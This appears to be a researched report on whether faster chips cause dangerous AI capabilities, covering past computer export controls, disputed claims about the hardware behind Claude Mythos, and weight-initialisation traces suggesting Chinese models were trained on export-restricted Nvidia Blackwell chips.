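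How much a computer's speed mattered varied greatly between tasks. The United States designed its first hydrogen bombs with computers far slower than a home PC of the 1990s. Faster machines helped with more detailed simulations, but buyers also needed suitable programs, test data and people who knew how to use them.

The US General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, reviewed the policy in 1998. It said the Stanford study lacked enough evidence that the spread of fast computers could no longer be controlled, and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. The Stanford researchers said the government data they needed were inadequate. The government was therefore setting precise speed limits without a good account of what foreign militaries could do with faster computers.

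In December 2000 the auditors went further and called the system ineffective. Officials controlled individual machines, but a buyer could link many slower ones together. The auditors also considered MTOPS an outdated measure of performance.

### The PlayStation 2 and Iraq

Sony released the PlayStation 2 in Japan in March 2000. The following month, Japan's trade ministry placed the console under export controls for goods with possible military uses, so people needed permission to take larger quantities abroad. Press reports said the console's fast image processing might help guide missiles. The ministry had not reported that anyone had built a missile that used one.

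That December the American website WorldNetDaily reported that Iraq had bought as many as 4,000 of the consoles in the United States. The website cited a secret Defense Intelligence Agency report and an unnamed intelligence expert. According to the story, 12 to 15 linked consoles could provide enough computing power to control a drone.

The claim does badly on the four tests for claims about hardware. First, it is unclear whether Iraq had the consoles. WorldNetDaily did not publish the intelligence report, and no public evidence of the shipments seems to have emerged. Iraq was under international sanctions, so secret purchases would have been plausible, but a motive for smuggling the consoles is not evidence of how the buyers planned to use them.

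The story's estimate of computing power was also incomplete. Sony gave the main processor a peak speed of 6.2 billion 32-bit operations per second, so 15 consoles could in theory have reached 93 billion. But each had only 32 megabytes of main memory, and Sony did not yet sell a network adaptor or a kit for running ordinary software on the console. The peak figure doesn't measure how fast linked consoles could have done any military calculation.

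No one showed that 15 consoles could fly a drone. A drone needs an airframe, sensors, a radio link and reliable control software, and none of these comes with a games console. Skilled people can adapt consoles for serious computing. An American supercomputing centre linked about 70 PlayStation 2s for scientific work in 2003, and the US Air Force built a much larger system from PlayStation 3s in 2010. But both teams also had time, expertise and the right software.

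Other hardware could easily have done the job. Moravec estimated that image tracking in smart bombs and cruise missiles needed about 10 MIPS, which any ordinary PC in 2000 far exceeded. Iraq had also been converting L-29 training jets into drones since the mid-1990s, years before the PlayStation 2 existed.

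## Did new chips make Claude Mythos dangerous?

Nobody has shown that new chips made Claude Mythos dangerous. In spring 2026 commentators began saying that Mythos was the first model trained on Nvidia's GB300 chips, and some treated the chips as the cause of its sudden skill at hacking. Anthropic has not said which chips it used for Mythos, and a remark attributed to the head of Amazon's cloud business suggests it used a different one. A weaker but more defensible claim is that new systems with more linked memory, from several chip makers, have made very large models practical to train and run.

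### From a leak to a causal claim

On 26 March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system exposed material about an unreleased Anthropic model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic confirmed the model existed and called it a step change, but didn't formally announce it until 7 April.

The earliest dated GB300 claim that is easy to trace falls between those two dates, though there may be earlier ones. In a 1 April podcast, *Claude Mythos Changes Everything. Your AI Stack Isn't Ready*, Jones (2026) called Mythos the first model trained on GB300 chips. The episode's published summary adds "confirmed by Anthropic" to the same sentence, so a reader could easily think that Anthropic had confirmed the chips. But the summary's list of companies credits Anthropic only with confirming that the model exists. The summary also misspells Capybara, an internal name for the model, as "Capibera", which suggests that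 software produced the summary from the audio.

A second summary, *Claude Mythos Forces AI Stack Simplification Now*, written by one of xAI's Grok models, contains nearly the same ambiguous sentence. Neither summary gives a source for its claim about the chips. According to the second, OpenAI and Google would soon have similarly large models trained on GB300s. Google trains its main models on its own TPUs, so this prediction makes the hardware claim less credible.

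*Nvidia GB300*, a machine-written note on the same argument, calls the chip the "hardware causal driver". It argues that the GB300 let Anthropic train a much larger model, that larger models are generally more capable, and that hacking skill came with the other capabilities. The scaling-law experiments support the second claim quite well. There is no public evidence for the first, and the third is uncertain because developers can change a particular skill a great deal through data and post-training.

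The claim reached a much larger audience through Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, which described Mythos as "the first of a new crop of AI models" trained on next-generation GPUs. The article probably appeared between 16 and 18 April, because it mentions a statement that German banks made on a Thursday, and a blog, The Greek Courier (2026), had copied the article by 18 April. The article names neither the chip nor a source, and Anthropic did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

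After mentioning the chips, Scientific American's sentence describes how Mythos's abilities had alarmed financial firms. A reader could easily conclude that the chips made the model dangerous, though the magazine did not say so. The sentence also calls the chips GPUs. Trainium and TPUs are not GPUs, so if Anthropic trained Mythos on either of them, the sentence is wrong however new the chips were.

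### The competing claim about Trainium

Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), reportedly said that "all of Anthropic's latest models are trained on Trainium". Smith's *AWS CEO*, an article labelled as AI-generated, attributes the quotation to a public appearance reported on social media, but doesn't identify the event or give a transcript.

The quoted words do not mention Mythos. Smith took "latest models" to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. In the week of the Mythos announcement, the newsletter TheWhiteBox reported that the AWS chief had confirmed Trainium as the chip behind Mythos. It apparently based this on the same remark. Later in the same issue, it said Anthropic had used GB300-type racks for Mythos, then added in brackets that Anthropic had likely used Amazon's Trainium2.

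Even if the quotation is accurate, its meaning is unclear. "Latest" depends on when Garman was speaking and whether he meant models that customers could already use. "Trained on Trainium" could describe all of the training or only one stage. Garman also sells Trainium chips, so he has as much reason as Nvidia to claim credit for a famous model.

Anthropic probably does a large part of its training on Trainium, judging by the companies' announcements. In October 2025 Anthropic said its strategy was based on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. In April 2026 it wrote that it trains and runs Claude on all three and matches each job to the chips that suit it best. When it announced a larger deal with Amazon, Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider" for its most important work. Amazon said the deal covers up to 5 gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips to train and run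 Anthropic's models. Neither company connected a chip with Mythos in these statements.

The best-known part of this hardware is Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips there. Most of them were serving users, but Anthropic used a portion for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when demand rose. Nobody could therefore tell from Rainier's size how much training took place there.

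In Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs*, Garman describes Trainium2 as oversubscribed and its successor, Trainium3, as only just generally available. Anthropic did not expect to have Trainium3 at scale until later in 2026, but it was already using a version of Mythos internally by 24 February. If Trainium did most of the training, the chip was almost certainly Trainium2, which was already running Claude in October 2025. In that case, new chips would have contributed little to Mythos.

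### What Anthropic has disclosed about training

Anthropic published a 245-page system card with the announcement, mostly about the model's abilities and safety tests. It describes the training data in general terms, as a mixture of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Ríos and colleagues, looking at Anthropic's models generally, found no public statement of which hardware trained which model. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, called Mythos a "black box" because outsiders know what it can do but not how Anthropic built it.

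The synthetic data complicates any claim about the hardware behind Claude Mythos. Other models wrote part of the training data, perhaps months before the final training run and on different machines. A full list of the chips in that run would omit the computing used to write that data.

Later disclosures were more detailed but still don't single out Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company's 2026 filing lists four families of chips: Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. The filing doesn't give the share of each. Anthropic describes its computing capacity as a single resource shared between training, research and serving customers, and doesn't disclose how it is divided. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) quotes a similar description from November, "one fungible pool of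 compute". So if Anthropic bought GB300s, that wouldn't show that it had trained anything on them. It could also have used one kind of chip for pretraining and another for reinforcement learning.

### Running Claude on GB300

People sometimes cite Microsoft's data centres as evidence for the GB300 claim. *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported on 29 June that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, could now use Claude models running on GB300s. NVIDIA's *Claude Meets Blackwell Ultra* announces the same service.

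This is irrelevant to how Anthropic trained Mythos. A trained model is a set of parameters that a company can copy to any chips with enough memory and the right software. Running the model there doesn't change its parameters. The Azure service also opened almost twelve weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, although that doesn't rule out earlier use of GB300s for training.

Nvidia does advertise the use of its chips for training when it can. NVIDIA (2026) describes Muse Spark Open, a coding model that Meta released in October 2026, as trained on GB300 systems. Nvidia also reports that the American company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the kind used in a GB300. In the Azure announcement, however, Nvidia describes Claude as running on the chips. Anthropic may have preferred to keep its training hardware private, but Nvidia would have had an obvious reason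 to publicise the most talked-about model of the year as the first one trained on its newest product.

The most impressive figures for GB300 are also about running models. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) repeats Nvidia's claims that GB300 systems produce up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as the older Hopper generation, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. Compared with its predecessor, GB200, its cost advantage is at most 1.5 times, for long inputs such as a large codebase. None of these figures measures how much training on the chip improves a model.

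### Huang's "mundane capacity"

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that Mythos had needed only "fairly mundane capacity", of a kind available in China.

Huang had a commercial reason to say so. US export controls limit what Nvidia can sell to Chinese customers, and they look less useful if those customers already have the hardware for a model like Mythos. It is also unclear how much he knew, since Nvidia supplies only part of Anthropic's chips. Still, his remark is hard to reconcile with the GB300 claim, because he could have credited GB300, his company's flagship system, and did not.

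The main objection is that even if a chip is available, a given developer may not be able to use as many as it needs. By estimates from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had more than 20 times as much hardware at the end of 2025 as DeepSeek and its parent fund had that January. DeepSeek may have added hardware during the year, but in December it still blamed a lack of training compute for gaps in its model's knowledge. Even if Anthropic used ordinary chips, as Huang says, he could be wrong that a Chinese company could have done the same.

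Nvidia, however, tells customers in a post about training on GB300 systems that greater efficiency lets researchers train larger models, run more experiments and reach the frontier sooner. This can be true even if Mythos used mundane hardware, because a faster chip can help without being necessary. But Nvidia stresses the power of its chips when selling them and their ordinariness when arguing against export controls, so neither statement is good evidence about how Anthropic trained Mythos.

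### What more linked memory makes possible

The best argument for the importance of new hardware doesn't depend on GB300. It starts from the problem of running a very large model.

Chips have to read the parameters they need from memory each time they produce a token. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so a company spreads it over many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Links between chips in the same system are much faster than links between systems. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, for example, is a rack of 72 GPUs joined to work as one. Each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others in the rack. According to NVIDIA, the connection out of the rack carries 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second for each GPU, which is one-eighteenth as much.

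TheWhiteBox works through the memory for a model with ten trillion parameters, the rumoured size of Mythos. At one byte for each parameter, the model takes up 10 of the rack's 21 terabytes. The rest can hold the intermediate results that the system stores for each conversation, which come to about 50 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens:

21 − 10 = 11 terabytes free

11,000 gigabytes / 50 gigabytes ≈ 220 conversations at once

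An older server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 16 such servers just to store the parameters. The chips would then have to communicate over the slow links.

Companies can run a model across several servers. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, for example, describes a set-up for serving the model from 40 servers with a total of 320 GPUs. TheWhiteBox overstates the difficulty when it concludes that this can't be done and that developers had avoided larger models for this reason. Spreading a model across servers usually makes it slower or more expensive to run, and a developer may decide that customers wouldn't pay for it. This affects which models a company chooses to build, but it isn't a physical limit on what it can train.

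All of this arithmetic is about inference, which means running a model. It matters for training mainly because reinforcement learning uses inference to produce the model's attempts at problems. Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers might accept much slower inference for reinforcement learning than for serving users. If so, a shortage of linked memory would delay the sale of a large model more than its training.

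Pretraining benefits in another way. In a mixture-of-experts model, different chips hold different groups of parameters, and the system has to send each token to the right ones at every layer. NVIDIA argues that this traffic, more than the arithmetic, increasingly limits training speed, and that keeping it inside the rack solves much of the problem. It reports a record of 1,648 × 10¹² operations per second for each GPU while pretraining a model with the design of DeepSeek V3. If 2,048 GPUs could keep up that speed, they would do the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the original V3 run in:

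3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2,048 × 1.648 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 980,000 seconds, or about 11 days

DeepSeek needed about 57 days on the same number of H800s. The record is a vendor's best result, and real runs lose time to faults and restarts. Still, a fivefold speedup is large enough to change what a developer can attempt, though it would not make V3 itself any better.

Google and Amazon, like Nvidia, build systems in which many chips share fast links. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) rated Amazon's Trainium best for memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, relative to total cost. Nvidia's own GB200 racks had also linked 72 GPUs before GB300 did. The argument from linked memory is therefore about a general change in hardware around 2025 and gives no reason to single out one chip.

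It also does not explain why Mythos became so good at hacking in particular. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so model size alone should produce a broad improvement. Heavy use of reinforcement learning on programming could explain a jump in hacking at least as well, because a program can check whether code works or an attack succeeds. The two may also have combined, with reinforcement learning improving a larger model more than it would a smaller one, as Khatri and colleagues found in mathematics. Anthropic has not published experiments that would separate these effects.

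### Mythos and the four tests

Anthropic may have used some GB300s to train Mythos, but no public evidence shows that it did. The claim goes back to a podcast that, judging by its summaries, gave no source. The Trainium remark that contradicts it is second-hand and doesn't name the model. Anthropic seems more likely to have used Trainium2 for a large share of the work, since it calls AWS its main training provider and already had a huge number of those chips. A statement from Anthropic that named Mythos, the chip and the stage of training would settle the question.

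Public estimates of how much training compute Mythos took are guesses. TheWhiteBox wrote that Anthropic had spent at least $10 billion on the model. That seems implausible for a model that was in use by February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's total compute bill, including research and the cost of serving customers, was $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

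The rumoured size doesn't lead to a firm number either. If Mythos has ten trillion parameters and uses the same share of them on each token as DeepSeek V3, about 5.5%, then 550 billion take part in each calculation. The total then depends on the amount of training data. With 20 tokens for each of those parameters, and then with 100 trillion tokens, it comes to:

6 × (5.5 × 10¹¹) × (1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

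6 × (5.5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Starting from hardware gives an even wider range. An Amazon engineer told Albergotti that Rainier could reach 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Suppose that Anthropic trained Mythos there for 100 days at 40% utilisation. If it had used every chip around the clock, the total would be:

(1.3 × 10²¹) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

If it had used a quarter of the chips for a third of each day, which is closer to the evening training Albergotti described, the total would be a twelfth of that, or about 3.7 × 10²⁶. Amazon's figure also appears to be for 8-bit arithmetic, so the totals would be roughly half as large for a 16-bit run.

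The highest of these numbers is more than a hundred times the lowest. That range is far too wide to show that Mythos used more compute than GPT-4.5, which took somewhere between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a realistic utilisation.

Mythos has the dangerous capability, within limits. It was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and Scientific American reports that it succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But the targets had hardly any defences, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

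Claude Mythos would probably have gained the same capability on other hardware, though perhaps later or at a higher price. Several of the estimates above of its training compute are within the range for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained on H100s about a year earlier, so older chips could have supplied that much compute. If the true figure is nearer to 10²⁷ FLOP or beyond, newer and faster systems would have mattered more, but the options would still have included Trainium and TPUs as well as GB300.

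If the chips made Mythos dangerous, they should have had a similar effect on other models trained on the same generation of hardware. Muse Spark Open is one of the few advanced models whose GB300 training is documented. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion on each token. Meta designed it for programming, but neither it nor Trinity Large has become known for a leap in hacking like that of Mythos. NVIDIA also reports that Runway, a video software company, trained GWM-1 on Blackwell chips. GWM-1 simulates scenes in real time, a task unrelated to hacking. These models show that training on Blackwell chips is not enough to produce hacking ability like that of Mythos. They don't show that compute is unimportant, because they may have used much less of it than Mythos did.

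Moving to another maker's chips takes time because developers have to rewrite kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each calculation on a chip. Anthropic says that preparing its software for a new kind of chip used to take up to a year. If it had planned to train Mythos on one kind of chip and then lost access, the delay could have been serious. According to Downing, Anthropic now says that Mythos Preview wrote almost all of the kernels needed for AMD's MI355X and had one model processing prompts on it in about three days. This is the company's own account, and it covers only part of running a model, not training one. If training software turns out to be as easy to convert, developers will be able to switch chips much more quickly than they could when Anthropic trained Mythos.

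## What do traces of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models show?

The traces show that four Chinese developers very probably had access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies may not export to China without a US licence. The developers probably also trained some of their 2026 models on these chips. But the traces don't show where the chips were, and there is little sign that Blackwell itself gave the models dangerous abilities.

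DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group publish their models' parameters, so researchers can look there for evidence of the hardware. Outsiders could not find out which chips Anthropic used for Claude Mythos, partly because the company keeps that model's parameters private.

### The allegations and the replies

Blackwell is the generation after Hopper and includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand of these chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes the route alleged by The Information's unnamed sources. Smugglers reportedly had the chips installed in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for server equipment makers to inspect the systems, then took them apart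 and shipped them to China.

A senior US official made a similar allegation in February 2026, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in Inner Mongolia, and would remove any technical signs that it had used American hardware. The official would not tell Reuters how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

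Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Nvidia had answered earlier smuggling claims only in general terms. DIGITIMES, a technology newspaper, reported that the company supports only officially licensed products and that its chief executive saw no concrete evidence of people reselling AI chips.

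In July 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused a second developer, Moonshot AI, of buying servers with GB300 chips and using more GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. Like the earlier official, he published no technical evidence.

### How starting values reveal a chip

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the small nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs, published the group's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which presents evidence of such traces.

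His method relies on what happens just before training. Software fills the model's parameters with random-looking numbers, which it calculates from a single starting number called a seed. The same seed and settings always produce the same numbers. To save time, the chip splits this job among many threads, or parallel workers. For a large model, PyTorch, the most common training software, uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processing units. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, lists the totals:

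| Chips | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

The number of threads determines where each random number ends up. Suppose 48 threads take turns filling a long list. The first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, it puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. In this example, only 6% of the numbers land in the same place both times.

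Training then changes most of the parameters. A model has a row of parameters for every token it can recognise, including some tokens that never appear in its training data. The rows for those unseen tokens can keep their starting values exactly. Many other parameters keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

To identify the chip, DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving values. With so many attempts, some combination will look like a match by luck. He estimated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The best matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. He also tested each result on parameters left out of the search, to guard against fitting a pattern to noise.

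The tests on real chips are easier to interpret than these statistics. DePue found the same seed in DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026). Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, reports that a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash. The Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) adds that 16 more rows were closely correlated and that training had partly changed the other eight. An H100 reproduced none of these rows, but it reproduced all 57,344 surviving values from V3, which the B300 could not. Since the seed was the same, a difference in chips is the obvious explanation.

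DePue tested 13 of the surviving rows in Moonshot's Kimi K3, and a rented GB200 reproduced all of them. Each row of a model this size contains thousands of values, so the test covered far more than 13 values.

DePue found one other way to produce the Blackwell patterns. AMD's MI300X has 304 processing units, and a user can configure it to run with 148 or 152 of them. The United States also restricts exports of this chip to China. AMD and Nvidia chips sometimes give slightly different results for the same calculation, and V4-Flash has 377 surviving values where they would differ. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. AMD chips are still an unlikely explanation for those models, because a developer would have had to switch off half of every chip for no obvious benefit.

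DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it matched the disclosure every time. This supports the method, but one that was wrong 10% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of matching all 24. The number of Blackwell models among the 24 also matters, because the method could be less reliable for newer chips than for Hopper. At least one comparison involves Blackwell, since Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra shows the 152-unit pattern and its technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of training.

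### Which models carry the traces?

All four developers' earlier models match Hopper, and the change to Blackwell came within a few months in 2026.

| Developer | Earlier model with a Hopper pattern | Later models with a Blackwell pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) |
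| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

V4-Flash and M3 match the B200 or B300, and the other four match the GB200 or GB300. DeepSeek therefore seems to have had access to two kinds of Blackwell system. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with more post-training, so the six models probably came from five large training runs.

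Most of the parameters in Kimi K2.7-Code, another Moonshot model, match Hopper-era chips, and a small part matches the B200 or B300. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* cites this model as evidence that developers trained most of the models on a mix of chips, but it is only one model, and an unusual one.

Other Chinese developers don't seem to have switched from Hopper chips. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all have traces that match Hopper. He found no recognisable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have changed its software or removed the traces, as the US official had predicted, but a missing pattern is poor evidence of either. The method doesn't work on every model, and developers who know about it can now set their starting values differently.

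### Estimating DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute

The traces reveal the kind of chip but not how many there were. Unemployment Labs estimated the numbers separately, from each model's size and amount of training data, and gives 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs for DeepSeek-V4-Pro over two to three months. It assumed a utilisation of 35%. A GB200 has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each GPU in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly two and a half times that of an H100. The smallest and largest combinations give:

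2,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

2,500 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about three to five times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, but less than half as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Unemployment Labs started from an estimate of training compute and worked out how many chips it would take, so multiplying the chips by their speed mostly recovers that estimate and isn't an independent measurement. The calculation can still reveal an unreasonable assumption. According to NVIDIA, V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token. Dividing the compute by 6 × 49 billion gives 31 to 58 trillion training tokens, two to four times as many as V3 had, which is plausible for a model released 16 months later.

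Unemployment Labs gives a much wider range of 750 to 6,000 GPUs, or about 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The top of this range is a third of the lowest realistic estimate for GPT-4.5.

The group has also published different totals for the five runs. In The Indian Express, Barik reports an estimate of about 12,000 GPUs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. That total includes 3,000 for V4-Pro and 4,500 for Kimi K3. Another version gives 2,000 to 3,000 for K3, and its best estimates for all five runs total 6,600 to 9,250. The traces can't explain the difference because they don't show how many GPUs were used. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the researchers are not confident in these estimates.

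### Starting values and the rest of training

A developer could create a model's starting values on one machine and train it on another. But each chip in the training cluster usually sets its own share of the parameters just before the run begins, so both steps tend to happen on the same kind of hardware. Unemployment Labs treats the traces as evidence that the models were trained on Blackwell chips, but doesn't call them proof. Some press reports were less careful, such as Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, which describes the patterns as fingerprints from training, though it adds that the models may not have been trained entirely on Nvidia chips.

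Tom's Hardware describes a report that Moonshot could not get enough chips in one place to train Kimi K3 and had to link eight-chip Blackwell servers across several data centres. Those servers normally contain B200s or B300s, which have 148 processing units each, but K3's starting values match a chip with 152. The report may be wrong about the servers, or Moonshot may have created the starting values on a GB200 or GB300 system and done some of the training elsewhere. The traces in K2.7-Code suggest that Moonshot had access to both kinds of chip.

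The location of the chips is also unknown. Kratsios said some of Moonshot's were in Thailand, and the US official said DeepSeek's were in China. If DeepSeek or Moonshot rented the chips abroad, they may not have broken any law. According to Kasanmascheff, US licensing rules can cover sales to a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. But Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* concludes that it doesn't currently seem illegal for Chinese companies to rent Blackwell chips in another country.

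Independent checks were still limited in mid-November, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he hasn't named them, and both companies compete with the developers of the tested models. According to a 14 November analysis cited in Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, the public code lacked the data for V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro. But anyone can download the models and rent a B300, so a serious error should be fairly easy to find. The Vanguard found no comment from the companies named in the report.

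### What did the chips add?

Blackwell chips probably gave DeepSeek some of the extra compute it had said it needed and helped it train a larger model than before. A rough estimate from the MIT regression is that four times as much compute would raise DeepSeek V3's adjusted MMLU-Pro score from 73.2% to about 81%. Uncertainty in the regression alone gives a range of 78% to 85%. This would be a useful gain in general knowledge, but it is no basis for predicting a new skill in hacking or biology.

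DeepSeek could probably have supplied the same compute with older chips. At equal utilisation, 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs match about 5,000 to 6,250 H100s. SemiAnalysis attributes about 50,000 Hopper chips to DeepSeek and its parent fund, which is far more than that. Some of those may have been H20s, a much slower version for the Chinese market, and slower links would also have reduced utilisation on a model this large. DeepSeek may also have needed its Hopper chips for experiments and for serving users. Still, the estimates suggest that Blackwell chips made training V4-Pro faster and more convenient, but don't show that they were necessary.

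The hacking tests don't show an obvious advantage for Blackwell either. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better on AISI's simulated network than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which probably used Blackwell. GLM-5.2 may have been trained on older Hopper chips, since Z.ai's newest readable model matches Hopper. Kimi K3, which has a Blackwell pattern, later completed the whole network. But its estimated GPU count overlaps with V4-Pro's in one version of the report, so the type and number of chips may not explain why it did better than V4-Pro.

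These comparisons involve only a few models, which also differ in data, methods and release date. Chinese developers were already close to the frontier on general tests before the Blackwell models appeared. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, estimated that Chinese models were about three to six months behind American ones in May 2025. AISI's later figure of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 covers only hacking, so comparing the two estimates does not measure how much of the gap Blackwell closed.

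### Distillation and Chinese chips

US officials have also accused Chinese developers of distillation. The official who spoke to Reuters said DeepSeek had probably drawn on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Particle's *U.S. Says DeepSeek Trained New AI on Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using a sophisticated system to extract information from Anthropic's models for Kimi K3. DePue's findings support the officials' claims about chips but can't show whether distillation occurred, because starting values contain nothing from another company's model.

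Distillation could be as important as the chips. It can involve copying a stronger model's answers, but a developer can also have the stronger model judge the quality of a newer model's answers, as Deccan Herald explains. GPT-4o did much the same for Llama 3.1 8B in the persuasion experiments. If Moonshot used Claude in this way, K3's abilities would depend on Anthropic's hardware as well as Moonshot's.

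The way these companies work may matter too. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* says their researchers are more willing to do unglamorous work that improves the final model. This claim rests on impressions from visits and conversations, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

Large models trained on Chinese-made chips would be the clearest evidence that restricted hardware is unnecessary, but there are few examples. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", clusters of specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in that model. Z.ai trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips. Epoch AI (2026) studied 1,604 Chinese job advertisements and concluded that developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely pretrain large models on them.

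Chinese developers still want Nvidia chips for two main reasons. US limits on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce good chips in large numbers, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, full of bugs and poorly documented. A researcher at a large Chinese company told the source cited by Tom's Hardware that domestic chips were still a generation or two behind Nvidia's and made it difficult or impossible to train a frontier model. The researcher is anonymous, but developers' efforts to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips also suggest that domestic chips fall short.

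### Do export controls limit dangerous capabilities?

Export controls can limit dangerous capabilities only if they reduce the compute that Chinese developers can use, and if the lost compute would have produced those capabilities. The evidence is much better for the first condition than for the second.

An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls because the compute in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. After one year at that rate, a developer that can't buy more or better chips has less than a quarter of the compute it needs to keep up, and after two years it has about an eighteenth. Hardware estimates fit this argument. Even 4,500 Blackwell GPUs, the higher figure for Kimi K3, have the peak speed of only about 11,000 H100s, while Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s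 for GPT-4.5.

How much compute Chinese developers could buy without controls is hard to predict. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the US advantage in AI compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The result depends on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 handles less well than Blackwell does. The institute also warns that making H200s for China would use up memory and manufacturing capacity that Nvidia needs for Blackwell chips.

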